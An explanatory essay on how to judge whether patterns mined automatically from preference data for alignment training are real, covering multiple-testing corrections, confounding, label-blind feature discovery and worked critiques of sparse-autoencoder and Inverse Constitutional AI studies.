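# How to trust patterns that automated tools discover in alignment training data

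## Mining preference data for patterns, and how a finding can fail

Preference data are collections of prompts, each with two responses and a label recording which one a person, or sometimes a language model, judged better. Developers use these collections to shape how a language model behaves after its initial training on text. A large public collection can hold more than 100,000 comparisons, too many for anyone to read, so since 2024 several research groups have built tools that search the data automatically and report patterns in plain language, such as "annotators here vote against refusals".

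Developers can act on such reports. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) found that same pattern in votes from the chatbot comparison site LMArena, then reversed the labels on up to 1,000 pairs and trained a new model on the relabeled data. Reversing labels is sensible if the pattern is real and accurately described, but otherwise it damages good data. A mined pattern can fail in several unrelated ways, and a check for one may not catch the others.

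### Preference pairs and what training does with them

Movva and colleagues split the making of a preference pair into three stages: someone supplies a prompt, a language model typically writes two responses, and a judge labels the better one. The second stage limits what we can learn from the data. If the two responses to every prompt are equally formal, the labels contain no information about whether the judges prefer formality.

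Developers commonly train on the pairs in one of two ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a reward model, a network that scores responses, to score preferred responses above rejected ones. They then adjust the language model towards high-scoring responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly, raising the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones.

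Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, set out the mathematics behind both. Training looks for the model with the highest expected reward, minus a penalty of strength β for drifting away from the starting model π₀. For a prompt x and a response y with reward r(x, y), the best solution is

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

Training thus multiplies each response's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Suppose the reward includes an accidental bonus of 0.7β for bulleted lists. Training then roughly doubles the probability of a response with a list, relative to an otherwise equal response without one. This happens on every prompt where the bonus applies, whether or not a list is useful there.

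Researchers used to look for such accidents by measuring properties they already suspected, like length or politeness. Newer tools search for properties nobody listed beforehand. One such tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites a numerical representation of text as a few active features from a learned list. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue that SAEs are useful for discovering unknown concepts, which simpler methods do poorly, even though those methods are better at detecting a concept someone has already named.

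Here, a *feature* is any measurable property that can differ between the two responses in a pair. A *mined pattern* is a claim, found by an automated search, that a feature correlates with a response being preferred or rejected.

### The steps the tools share

The tools look quite different on the surface, but nearly all of them go through the same five steps.

1. Represent the responses. Movva and colleagues turn each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that reflects its meaning, and subtract one response's list from the other's. Other tools work on the text as it stands.
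2. Propose features. An SAE can learn them from the numbers. Alternatively, a language model can suggest them: Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, give a model one labelled pair at a time and ask for principles that would explain the choice. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, ask a model for surface patterns written as small pieces of code that return true or false on any text.
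3. Name the features. An SAE feature arrives as a column of numbers, so a language model reads a handful of pairs where the number is large and writes a phrase for what they have in common. Features that a language model proposed already have a name. What remains open there is whether the code, or the model applying the principle, follows it.
4. Relate each feature to the labels. Movva and colleagues fit a logistic regression and report a win-rate change: the difference in how often a response wins when it has the feature more than its rival does, compared with when it has it less. Findeis and colleagues count the labels that each principle gets right and wrong.
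5. Report the strongest. The tool sorts the features by size of effect or by some score, and the top of the list goes into the paper or onto the developer's screen.

The labels can enter at the second step or only at the fourth. The choice matters because a language model that sees which response won will nearly always come up with a reason, even if an annotator clicked the label at random. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore withhold the labels from the proposing model, and an SAE trained on the responses alone never uses them.

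Withholding labels while patterns are proposed keeps each test fair, but when many patterns are tested, some will still pass by chance. *From Ideas to Actions* (2026), a study of business data, generated 23,308 candidate patterns without reference to the outcomes and found 9,535 of them significant in unadjusted tests. It warns that generating patterns this way does not remove the problem of many tests.

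### What chance alone produces

The p-value, the standard measure of luck, is the probability of seeing data at least as extreme as the data observed if the feature has no effect. It is not the probability that the finding is false. By convention, many researchers call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05, so a feature with no effect still passes one time in twenty.

Now suppose a tool proposes 32 features, the number that Movva and colleagues' SAEs learn for each dataset, and suppose the annotators cared about none of them. Testing each at 0.05 gives 32 × 0.05 = 1.6 false positives on average. If the tests are independent, the chance that all 32 stay quiet is 0.95³², or 19%, so there is an 81% chance of at least one "discovery" in data that contain nothing to discover. (The average of 1.6 does not depend on independence; the 81% does.)

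That 81% is the familywise error rate, the probability of making at least one false discovery in a set of tests. The oldest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 32 features, each feature's p-value must be at or below 0.05/32, about 0.0016. This keeps the familywise error rate to at most 0.05, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026), a review of the same problem in particle physics, points out that the correction doesn't require the tests to be independent. When tests overlap heavily, though, the threshold is stricter than necessary.

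On the LMArena data, Movva and colleagues divide the significance threshold by 22 instead of 32, because only 22 features had descriptions that passed a quality check. Seven of the 22 have p-values below the resulting threshold of 0.0023. The smaller divisor is legitimate because the quality check doesn't use the preference labels. If they had dropped ten features because those looked unpromising against the labels, they would still have needed to divide by 32. Grosso and colleagues ask physicists who report a corrected p-value to state exactly what range they searched. The equivalent for preference data would be to report how many features the tool tested, including those it discarded.

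Bonferroni is designed for someone who wants no false discoveries at all. A developer listing patterns to investigate may prefer to control the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of false discoveries among all discoveries reported. Grosso and colleagues give the example of twenty reported findings of which one is false. The false share is 5%, but the familywise standard, which allows no false discoveries, has failed. Of the 9,535 nominally significant patterns in *From Ideas to Actions*, 6,313 remain significant under the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, the usual method for controlling the FDR, and only 327 under Bonferroni. In the 32-feature example, every discovery is false, so the FDR without correction equals the chance of making at least one false discovery, 81%.

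Rates of that order occur in a neighbouring field. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) compares methods for automatically discovering model behaviours, and four of them had average false discovery rates between 0.51 and 0.67. Those methods do not work on preference pairs, so the figures are weak evidence of how often mined preference patterns are false. But they show that half of the findings from an automated search can be wrong even when the list looks plausible.

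Using the same data twice causes two further errors. Overfitting happens when a rule matches the accidents of one sample as well as its regularities. A tool with more freedom in shaping its rules can match more accidents. Post-selection bias happens when an analyst picks a result because it looks strong, then judges it on the same data as if it had been the only candidate. In the 32-feature example, the largest positive estimate will on average be about two standard errors above zero, purely because it is the largest of 32. (The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the truth.) That feature's p-value is therefore misleading, and the estimate will exaggerate its effect.

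The simplest defence against both is to split the data in half. The tool searches for patterns only in the discovery half, and the analyst then tests them on the confirmation half. Some of the multiple-testing problem remains, because an analyst who carries over twenty patterns still runs twenty tests.

### What more data cannot fix

A confound is a second property that occurs alongside a feature and may be the real reason for the preference. Length is a common one. Longer responses have more room for lists, examples, caveats and nearly everything else, so if annotators like length, all of these will appear to be preferred. Bhalla and colleagues note that some features may be more common in chosen responses merely because those responses are longer. They therefore compare how strongly a feature is associated with chosen responses inside one cluster of pairs with how strongly it is in all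 other pairs. Movva and colleagues instead include the difference in word count in their regression.

A correlation produced by confounding is real, not a chance result, so it will reappear in the confirmation half of the data, and its p-value will shrink as the dataset grows. Statistical controls help only with confounds that somebody thought to measure, which limits their value for tools meant to find patterns nobody thought of.

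### Five claims that a pattern may make

Much of the disagreement over whether a mined pattern is "real" goes away once the claim is stated precisely. For example, "responses with lists win more often" could mean any of five things, ordered roughly from the weakest claim to the strongest.

1. The pattern holds in this sample. Among the pairs at hand, responses with more list formatting than their rivals won more often. Counting correctly is enough to establish it.
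2. The pattern holds in the population sampled. New pairs from the same kind of users, prompts and models would show it too. This takes a test on pairs outside the search, corrected for the number of patterns tested. The population is also narrower than "people": Movva and colleagues found that flippant jokes raise the predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena and lower it in HH-RLHF, an older dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness judgments.
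3. The description fits the feature. The underlying number might respond to headings or bold type, with "lists" merely the nearest phrase. The evidence needed is description fidelity: how well the plain-language name predicts where the feature is active. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), which mines the preferences of AI judges, writes each name from the five pairs with the strongest activations and tests it on 100 other pairs, also with strong activations. A pass supports the name where the feature is strong and leaves open what happens where it is weak.
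4. The feature itself moved the annotators. This needs an intervention, such as rewriting the list as prose, keeping the content, and asking people to choose again. Findeis and colleagues say plainly that they do not show causality and cannot tell whether annotators used the principles their method returns.
5. A model trained on the data will learn it. Here someone has to train a model and measure its behaviour. When Bhalla and colleagues did so, their predictions tracked the actual changes closely for patterns across the whole dataset (R² = 0.9, where 1 would be a perfect fit) and less well for patterns tied to particular kinds of prompt (R² = 0.58). They put the gap down to rarity, since many of those prompt clusters made up only about 0.1% of the data.

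A later claim among the five can be true even when an earlier one is false. Movva and colleagues note that a model can learn a feature that didn't cause anyone's choice, so the fifth claim can hold for a confounded feature even though the fourth does not. The reverse can also happen. In a dataset for judging whether one sentence contradicts another, Ravuru and Srivastava found a word pattern that multiplied the odds of one label by ten, but neither of the two models they trained relied on it.

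A smaller p-value strengthens support for the second claim but adds almost none for the third, fourth and fifth. But a developer who relabels data usually relies on at least the third, and often on the fifth.

### How sample size changes the danger

For a win rate near 50%, the standard error is √(0.25/n), where n is the number of pairs in which the two responses differ on the feature. With 100,000 pairs, it is 0.16 percentage points. The win-rate change is the difference between two groups of pairs, so its standard error is twice as large if each group holds half the data. The last column below gives the win-rate change that the most favourable-looking of the 32 features with no effect would show on average.

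| Pairs that differ on the feature | Standard error of win rate | Standard error of win-rate change | Best of 32 features with no effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 0.16 points | 0.32 points | +0.65 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 1.0 points | +2.1 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 3.2 points | +6.5 points |
| 100 | 5 points | 10 points | +21 points |

In the top row, chance is a minor concern. A feature whose responses win 50.5% of the time would pass even the Bonferroni threshold for 32 tests, though few developers would care about it. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports correlations with preference of about 0.017 for sentiment and −0.007 for politeness markers, and reasonably describes both as near zero. In 100,000 pairs, they would lie 5.4 and 2.2 standard errors from zero, so both would be significant at 0.05, and sentiment would easily pass the Bonferroni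 threshold too. With this many pairs, statistical significance shows little more than that an effect is not exactly zero, so the effect size is a better guide to whether the finding matters.

Large effects in large datasets are even less likely to be due to chance. The LMArena feature for refusing a request lowers the win rate by 31 points and occurs in 16% of pairs. If the dataset held 100,000 pairs, that drop would be almost forty standard errors. A better reason to doubt the finding is that the refusals may have had something else in common that explains the drop.

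Selection bias also fades when the signal is strong. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulated picking the best-looking of several candidates and then computing an ordinary 90% confidence interval for it, a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The interval contained the true value 89% of the time when the signal was strong, but less than 1% of the time when there was no signal.

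The sample size that matters for a feature is the number of pairs whose two responses differ on it, which can be tiny even in a huge dataset. One LMArena feature, ignoring an instruction to answer in a single word, occurs in about 1% of pairs and has an estimated effect of +2 points. The two data releases behind the analysis held roughly 240,000 pairs before filtering. Even if every pair had survived filtering, the standard error would be about 2 points, so the estimate is indistinguishable from zero. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that doubling the held-out judgments shrinks the smallest detectable gap only to about 1/√2 of its former size, so halving the gap takes four times the data.

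Single annotators are the extreme case. Findeis and colleagues drew up personal lists of three principles for two LMArena users who had left 9 and 12 labels, too few to set any aside for testing. A principle unrelated to a user's taste, which agrees with each label half the time, has a 2% chance of matching at least eight of nine labels. Among a hundred such independent principles, the chance that at least one does so is 86%. Each user's list improved predictions of that user's own labels but transferred poorly to the other user, which Findeis and colleagues take as a sign that the lists capture individual differences. They may well do so, but lists fitted only to noise in the 9 and 12 labels would have produced the same result.

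## What's In My Human Feedback: sparse autoencoder features in seven datasets

Instead of making personal lists, Movva and colleagues pool the votes in whole datasets and look for what the voters have in common. An SAE first finds recurring differences between paired responses, and a language model names each one. The method uses the votes only after these two steps. That order does more to make the results reliable than any other choice in the method.

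### From two responses to 32 numbers

Besides LMArena and HH-RLHF, the seven datasets include PRISM and Community Alignment, for which annotators started conversations about values and judged the answers. In the Reddit data, the comment with more upvotes counts as preferred. PKU-SafeRLHF covers helpfulness and safety, and the seventh dataset is a mixture of preference data for training the open model Tulu 3. Movva and colleagues remove questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding, because correctness may decide those votes and text embeddings are unlikely to capture it. The results therefore apply only to subjective conversations.

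For each pair of responses, *What's In My Human Feedback* computes an embedding of response A and one of response B, then subtracts the second from the first. The embeddings leave out the prompt, because including it made little difference to prediction on average. The SAE converts the resulting 1,536 numbers into 32, called features, sets all but the largest to zero (about four per pair remain), and uses the rest to approximate the original 1,536. Training reduces the error in this approximation. Because so few features are active for each pair, the error is smallest when each feature represents a difference that recurs across many pairs.

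Most SAEs allow only positive activations. When Movva and colleagues tried that, the SAE learned redundant pairs of features, one for "A has more of this" and another for "B has more of this". They therefore let the activations take either sign. A positive value means response A has more of the feature, a negative value means response B has more, and zero means the two don't differ on it.

Thirty-two features is very few for an SAE. The one that Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) use to analyse text in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* has 65,536 and takes a language model's internal activations as input. Movva and colleagues tried SAEs with 16 to 128 features and found that the larger ones had a higher share of near-duplicates and predicted votes no better. Still, on Community Alignment the 128-feature version found 72 distinct features against 24 for the 32-feature version,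 so the short list leaves things out. Narrow patterns are the most likely to be missing. For example, Jiang and colleagues found that maths prompts in a special format make Tulu 3 add the phrase "I hope it is correct", and a list of 32 broad differences is unlikely to include anything so specific.

A longer list raises the significance threshold only modestly. The Bonferroni threshold is about 3.2 standard errors with 32 tests and about 4.9 with 65,536, so running two thousand times as many tests requires effects only about 50% larger. For a dataset with many pairs, the better reason to keep the list short is that people can read it.

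To see whether the SAE was necessary, Movva and colleagues replaced it with two simpler ways of getting 32 numbers: the embedding dimensions that vary most, and the principal components, which are the directions of greatest variation. A language model named the features in all three sets from five pairs per feature, and a second model checked the names on other pairs. The SAE's main advantage is that it produces more features that people can describe. On average, 19.6 of its 32 features got a name that passed, compared with 12.7 for the embedding dimensions and 4.9 for the principal components.

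### The regression and the win-rate change

For each feature whose name passed, Movva and colleagues fit a separate logistic regression:

Pr(A wins) = σ(α + β·z + γ·ℓ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here z is the feature's value for the pair, ℓ is the difference in word count between the two responses, and σ turns any number into a probability. Both z and ℓ are rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1. Raising z by one standard deviation multiplies the odds that A wins by e^β if ℓ stays the same. If β is zero, the feature adds nothing to what length already predicts.

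Odds per standard deviation are hard to interpret, so "What's In My Human Feedback" also reports the change in win rate. This calculation drops pairs where the feature is inactive and replaces z with a marker that is 1 if A has more of the feature and 0 if B does. The win-rate change is A's predicted win rate when the marker is 1 minus its predicted win rate when the marker is 0, with length held equal. The figure of −31 points for refusals on LMArena means roughly that, between two equally long responses, the one that refuses wins 34.5% of the time and the other wins 65.5%.

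Each feature has its own regression, so overlapping features each get full credit for the same votes. The LMArena list includes refusing the request (−31 points), cautious and noncommittal framing (−21) and a generic one-sentence refusal (−8). These are probably not three separate findings about what voters dislike.

### What a dataset can measure, and what its annotators chose

Even before anyone looks at the votes, the features show which preferences a dataset can measure. Movva and colleagues call these measurable preferences. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, yet the two datasets' features have little in common. PRISM responses differ in whether the model engages at all on topics like abortion or religion, while Community Alignment responses differ in content, such as luxury or budget recommendations. This is probably because PRISM's responses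 came from 21 models, whereas Community Alignment's came from one model asked for four answers with diverse values. A developer can run this part of the analysis before paying for any labels.

In almost every dataset, voters preferred direct, on-topic answers and structured formatting. On Community Alignment, directly answering with practical suggestions raises the win rate by 36 points. On PRISM, giving an informative answer of several sentences instead of refusing or briefly acknowledging the request raises it by 44. Most other preferences are specific to one dataset, and some reverse between datasets. The most striking results, that voters disfavored refusals on LMArena and mentions of sustainability on Community Alignment, are also among the easiest to misread.

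Averages can also hide disagreement. Community Alignment records who cast each vote, so Movva and colleagues could estimate a separate coefficient for each annotator. Using prose instead of lists is the least popular feature in the dataset, but an estimated 18% of annotators prefer it. Adjusting this one coefficient to each annotator, using 16 of their conversations, raised the AUC (a measure of predictive accuracy) on their remaining conversations by up to 1.1%. The gain is small, but it is good evidence that the disagreement is real, because those remaining conversations were not used in the adjustment.

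### How well the features predict votes

AUC, the area under the curve, is the probability that the predictor gives response A a better chance of winning in a randomly chosen pair that A won than in a randomly chosen pair that B won. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. No predictor can reach 1 on preference data, because people given the same pair often disagree.

Movva and colleagues trained a reward model with 3 billion parameters on each dataset to estimate what is achievable. A version with 8 billion parameters did about as well. The SAE features have a mean AUC of 0.672 across the five datasets in the comparison, compared with 0.766 for the reward models.

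| Dataset | SAE features | Full embedding difference | Reward model | SAE's share of the reward model's gain over 0.5 | Named features that predict votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% | 7 of 22 |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% | 13 of 23 |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% | 29 of 31 |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% | 12 of 25 |
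| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% | 15 of 24 |

The average share is 67%, but it varies widely across datasets. On LMArena, a handful of readable features does nearly as well as a trained network, while on HH-RLHF the features miss most of what the reward model can predict. Most of that loss occurs before the SAE is applied, since the full embedding difference already falls 0.142 short of the reward model and the SAE loses another 0.060. Part of the loss comes from leaving out the prompt. Letting the prompt interact with the response raises the embedding's AUC on HH-RLHF from 0.647 to 0.674, which makes sense for a dataset about harmlessness, where whether a refusal is good depends on the request.

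A developer should therefore not treat the HH-RLHF list as a summary of what the annotators wanted. The number of significant features is a poor guide to how much the list explains, because it depends heavily on the number of pairs. HH-RLHF has twice as many significant features as LMArena, but they explain a third as much.

A good AUC supports claim 2, that the patterns hold in the population sampled, for the features taken together but not for any single feature. It doesn't support claim 3, that the description fits, because the regression uses only the SAE's numbers, not the names. The AUC would still be 0.700 if every name on the LMArena list were wrong.

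### Do people recognise the features?

Some Community Alignment annotators explained in writing why they chose a response. Movva and colleagues took 5,000 pairs with such explanations and asked a language model whether any of the four active features matched the annotator's explanation. It found a match for 60.4% of explanations, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features.

In a typical match, an annotator liked a bike-tour itinerary because the list format made the route easier to follow, and the active feature was the use of itemised lists. Other matches mean less because the judging model is instructed to ignore direction, so an annotator who enjoyed a discussion of AI counts as a match for the feature "does not discuss AI". The test can therefore show that a feature is relevant to the annotator's explanation, but not that the annotator had the preference that the regression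 found.

The baseline of 33.3% is high for features that aren't active in the pair, which suggests that some descriptions are broad or the judge accepts loose matches. Each explanation also has four chances to match. If those chances were independent, a rate of 60.4% would mean that each active feature has about a 21% chance of matching the stated reason, and 33.3% would mean about a 10% chance for each inactive one.

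The comparison is also difficult to interpret because active features describe how the two responses differ, which is what people naturally talk about when explaining a choice. Active features would therefore match more often than inactive ones even if they had no influence on the vote. A harder test would use only active features and check whether those that predict votes match more often than those that don't. The current result is decent support for claim 3, because people who never saw the SAE's output describe the pairs in similar terms. It is weak evidence for claim 4, that the feature itself influenced the annotators. Movva and colleagues note that people struggle to describe their own reasoning accurately.

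Three outside machine learning researchers also rated 47 features that predicted votes. By median rating, all 47 were interpretable and 41 were helpful, where "helpful" meant that the researchers would explore the concept further if they were studying the dataset. The paper calls this a basic "sniff test", which is fair, because the questions are about a feature's wording and a plausible made-up pattern would probably pass too. The researchers rated no made-up or non-predictive features for comparison. The ratings help judge whether the tool produces readable output, but they don't test any of the five claims.

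### Why testing on the same pairs is not circular

Movva and colleagues learn their features from a dataset and then test them on the same dataset. This looks like circular analysis, or "double dipping", which *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for when writing or reviewing* describes as using the same data first to characterise the variables and then to draw conclusions about them. In its example, researchers find no overall change in a group of neurons. They then sort the neurons by their initial activity and find that the quiet ones became more active. Chance alone can produce this, because a neuron that happened to be unusually quiet in one measurement will tend to be less quiet in the next.

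The sorting goes wrong because it uses the same noise that later shows up as the result. For a preference pattern, the relevant noise is in the votes, which the SAE doesn't use. If all the annotators had voted differently on the same responses, the SAE would have learned the same 32 features, and the same names would have passed the quality check. The ordinary p-value for each feature is therefore valid, as it would be if someone had listed the features before voting began.

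Geneticists rely on the same reasoning. DESeq2, a widely used program for finding genes whose activity differs between conditions, drops genes with low average counts before it tests the rest. *Moderated estimation of fold change and dispersion for RNA-seq data with DESeq2* explains that this is safe as long as the quantity used for filtering is independent of the test statistic when there is no real effect.

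*How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) warns against discovering categories and measuring effects in the same documents, and advises researchers to use one half for each. But the problem it describes most fully arises when text is the outcome of an experiment. If a treatment changes what people write, the topics that appear depend on who received the treatment, so reading the texts to find categories already means looking at the outcome. In preference data, the text comes first and the vote is the outcome. The paper also says that the problem disappears if the categories would have been the same however the randomisation had turned out. An SAE trained without labels automatically meets the equivalent condition, since its features would be the same however people had voted.

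*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) has a stricter rule, which requires the features to be statistically independent of the entire dataset, including its text. An SAE trained beforehand on other text satisfies this rule, but the SAEs of Movva and colleagues don't because they are trained on the same responses being studied. With about 49,000 weights between the embedding and the features (1,536 × 32), they may well learn quirks of those responses. These quirks could make a feature less useful on new data, but they wouldn't create a false link to votes that the SAE hadn't seen. The weaker condition therefore seems to be enough for testing whether a feature predicts votes.

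The argument fails if the votes help to choose the features. An earlier SAE method by Movva and other colleagues used labels in this way. As *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) summarises it, a statistical model first selects the features that best predict the label, and a language model names only those. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* also selected features by how well they predict preferences, and found that 5 to 10 concepts accounted for much of the predictable signal in six datasets. After this kind of selection, an ordinary p-value computed on the same data would be too small. Carlson does not filter features by outcome for related reasons, and says that filtering with other variables in the data would need a split sample.

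### Where the votes do get in

An SAE meant to be trained without preference labels can easily receive them by accident. Some datasets, including HH-RLHF, store each pair as "chosen" and "rejected", so subtracting one embedding from the other in that order would encode the label in the sign of every difference. Movva and colleagues randomly swap the two responses before subtracting. They do this to avoid position bias, but it also keeps the labels out of the SAE's input.

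What's In My Human Feedback uses the votes to choose which pairs to analyse. It leaves ties out of the regressions. On Reddit it keeps a pair only if the winning comment has at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the loser, and on PRISM it compares only the best and worst of four responses. These rules don't favour one direction of effect over the other, so they shouldn't produce false patterns. But they select for clear-cut choices, where effects are probably larger than in an ordinary pair.

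To choose features for researchers to rate, Movva and colleagues took the ten with the largest coefficients in each of five datasets, then put each dataset's ten into a joint regression on the same votes. Of the 50 features, 47 were significant, but the selection and the test share the same noise because both used the same votes.

The five datasets have 118 named features between them. If none had any effect, about 5.9 would still be significant at the 0.05 level by chance (118 × 0.05), and ranking by effect size would put nearly all of them in the top tens. Fifty features chosen in advance would produce only about 2.5 false positives. Ranking therefore more than doubles the expected number of false positives, but about six is still far fewer than the 47 significant features.

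The choice of significance threshold matters more towards the bottom of the list. The paper's full tables are the better guide because they use a Bonferroni threshold that counts every named feature. On PKU-SafeRLHF, all ten top features were significant in the joint regression, but only seven features in the whole dataset pass the Bonferroni threshold. On LMArena, eight top features were significant in the joint regression, and seven features in the whole dataset pass. At least four of the 47 features shown to the researchers therefore fail the stricter test. Across all seven datasets, 98 of the 160 named features pass it.

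### How many pairs, and which were held out?

Neither the October 2025 preprint nor the ICLR 2026 version gives the number of pairs left in each dataset after filtering, but the tables allow a rough estimate. If a feature is active in a share q of N pairs, the standard error of its win-rate change is about 1/√(qN). Given the reported effects and frequencies, about 14 of LMArena's 22 features would have passed the Bonferroni threshold with 100,000 pairs. Only seven did, which fits a sample of roughly 25,000.

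The same calculation gives around 20,000 pairs for PRISM, 40,000 for Reddit, 80,000 for HH-RLHF and well over 100,000 for Community Alignment, which the paper does describe as its largest dataset. These figures ignore the correction for length and could easily be off by a factor of two.

At 25,000 pairs, the LMArena vote against refusals is still about twenty standard errors from zero, too far for selection to explain. For a feature active in 12% of pairs, the standard error is about 1.8 points. Among 22 such features with no real effect, the largest estimate would be around 4 points in either direction. The few strongest effects would look much the same in any analysis, but several LMArena features have estimates of 3 to 5 points, so they deserve distrust.

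The ICLR version also describes no held-out split for the regressions on votes. This hardly matters for the AUC, because 32 coefficients fitted to pure noise in 20,000 pairs would score about 0.52 on those same pairs, far below the 0.671 on PRISM. For the individual features, learning them without the votes gives most of the protection that a split would. A split would still be worth having because it also protects the ranking and catches unforeseen mistakes in the pipeline.

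Movva and colleagues did run a check of this kind on how much annotators disagree about each feature. They divided the Community Alignment annotators into two groups and estimated the disagreement in each. The rankings of features by disagreement were similar in the two groups, with a rank correlation of 0.77. The same comparison for the average effects would take little work.

Splitting by annotator would also address the dependence between votes from the same person, which neither label-blindness nor a large number of pairs fixes. An ordinary logistic regression treats each pair as independent, but some Community Alignment annotators cast 200 or more votes. When tastes differ as much as they do over lists and prose, 200 votes from one person give less information about annotators in general than one vote each from 200 people. The standard errors are then too small for claim 2 if it is about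 annotators in general rather than just further votes from the same people.

### The names are less stable than the numbers

Label-blindness protects the link between a feature's values and the votes, but not the feature's name. Movva and colleagues repeated the analysis of HH-RLHF with a different embedding model, and again with a different random starting point for the SAE, and matched each feature to the one with the most similar description in the other run. Nearest-neighbour matching returns a match for every feature, even when no description in the other run is similar. They judge the matches to be very close, and many are, but some of the published examples are looser. For example, one embedding model produced a feature described as withholding instructions for a harmful or rude action, and its match under the other model was described as responding briefly, without specific information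 or concrete suggestions.

A developer who believed the first description might keep the labels as a record of safe behaviour, while one who believed the second might relabel the same pairs to discourage unhelpful answers. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that a short description rarely captures everything that activates a feature, and that descriptions are "only a starting point" for further study. They advise reading pairs across the whole range of a feature's values, including pairs where the feature is weak, which the model that wrote the description was not given.

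## Inverse Constitutional AI: patterns proposed, named and scored by language models

An SAE produces numbers first, and a language model names them afterwards. Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI), which Findeis and colleagues released in 2024 and revised in 2025, reverses this order. A language model first describes in a sentence what annotators seem to want, and a model then measures that preference by applying the sentence to other pairs. The name refers to constitutional AI, a training method in which a model judges responses by a written list of principles, called a constitution. ICAI starts from existing judgments and looks for a list that would reproduce them.

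### How the algorithm works

The formal goal is to find the list of at most n principles that lets a language model match the largest share of the original labels. Searching every possible list is infeasible, so the algorithm approximates the goal in five steps.

1. Propose. A model reads one pair together with its label and writes several principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
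2. Cluster. The program groups principles with similar meanings, using their embeddings.
3. Deduplicate. It keeps one principle from each group, chosen at random.
4. Test. A model reads each pair without the label and decides, for every principle, whether it favours the first response, favours the second or does not apply. The program then compares these answers with the labels.
5. Filter. The program drops principles that don't help, along with those that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by the number of labels they get right minus the number they get wrong, and keeps the top few, usually five.

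The ranking in the last step favours principles that apply to many pairs. On PRISM, a principle preferring overly lengthy responses applied to 96.9% of pairs and matched the label in 57.7% of those. A principle preferring numbered lists applied to only 17.7% of pairs but matched the label in 71.6% of those. Per 100 pairs in the dataset, the first matches about 15 more labels than it contradicts and the second about 8, so the first ranks higher despite being less accurate where it applies.

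The method's agreement with the labels depends mostly on testing and filtering. When Findeis and colleagues instead chose at random from the proposed principles, agreement fell from 66% to 41% in one experiment and from 87% to 52% in another. The model had seen the label for some pair when it wrote each principle, so a convincing reason for one label evidently does little to predict the labels on other pairs.

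### Which results come from unseen pairs

The main experiments compare a model's choices when it follows the discovered principles with its choices when it is only asked which response is better. On AlpacaEval, a set of 648 response pairs each labelled by four people, the model already does well without the principles because its default preferences resemble the annotators'. Findeis and colleagues therefore also reversed all the labels to test whether ICAI could recover preferences that differ from the model's.

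| Data | Pairs used to find principles | Pairs used to test them | Agreement with principles | Agreement without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaEval, original labels | 65 | 65 unseen | 68% | 73% |
| AlpacaEval, reversed labels | 65 | 65 unseen | 66% | 27% |
| AlpacaEval, reversed labels, larger run | 324 | 324 unseen | 61% | 34% |
| Synthetic preferences (e.g. cats over dogs) | 30 | the same 30 | 87% | 38% |
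| LMArena user A | 12 | the same 12 | 93% | 83% |
| LMArena user B | 9 | the same 9 | 94% | 89% |
| PRISM group A | 30 | the same 30 | 77% | 58% |
| PRISM group B | 80 | the same 80 | 61% | 57% |

The reversed AlpacaEval result is the best evidence that the method works, since the score on unseen pairs rises from 27% to 66%, far too large a jump for overfitting to explain. It is weaker evidence for any particular principle, because choosing whichever response the ordinary model rejects scores 72%, better than the whole list of principles. Findeis and colleagues suspect that a few contrary principles can push the model into an "opposite persona" that also reverses its judgment on pairs the principles don't cover.

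In another test, they used 100 pairs from HH-RLHF to find principles and 1,000 others to test them. A model given the principles did better than the ordinary model on both the helpfulness and harmlessness data.

Reusing the same pairs does little harm in the synthetic experiment, because the researchers wrote the underlying rules and could check whether the list contained them. They had no such check for the two LMArena users, and the improvements were about one label in twelve for one user and half a label in nine for the other.

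The PRISM experiment has a different problem because it used only pairs that Mistral-7b had won. Earlier research had found that group A ranked this model unusually high. To find out why, Findeis and colleagues gave ICAI 30 pairs in which a member of group A had preferred Mistral to another model, and ICAI returned principles about conciseness. But any trait that sets Mistral apart from its rivals would predict the winner of these pairs, even if the group had voted at random. Testing the principles on unseen pairs chosen the same way would not fix this. A fair test would include the pairs that Mistral lost.

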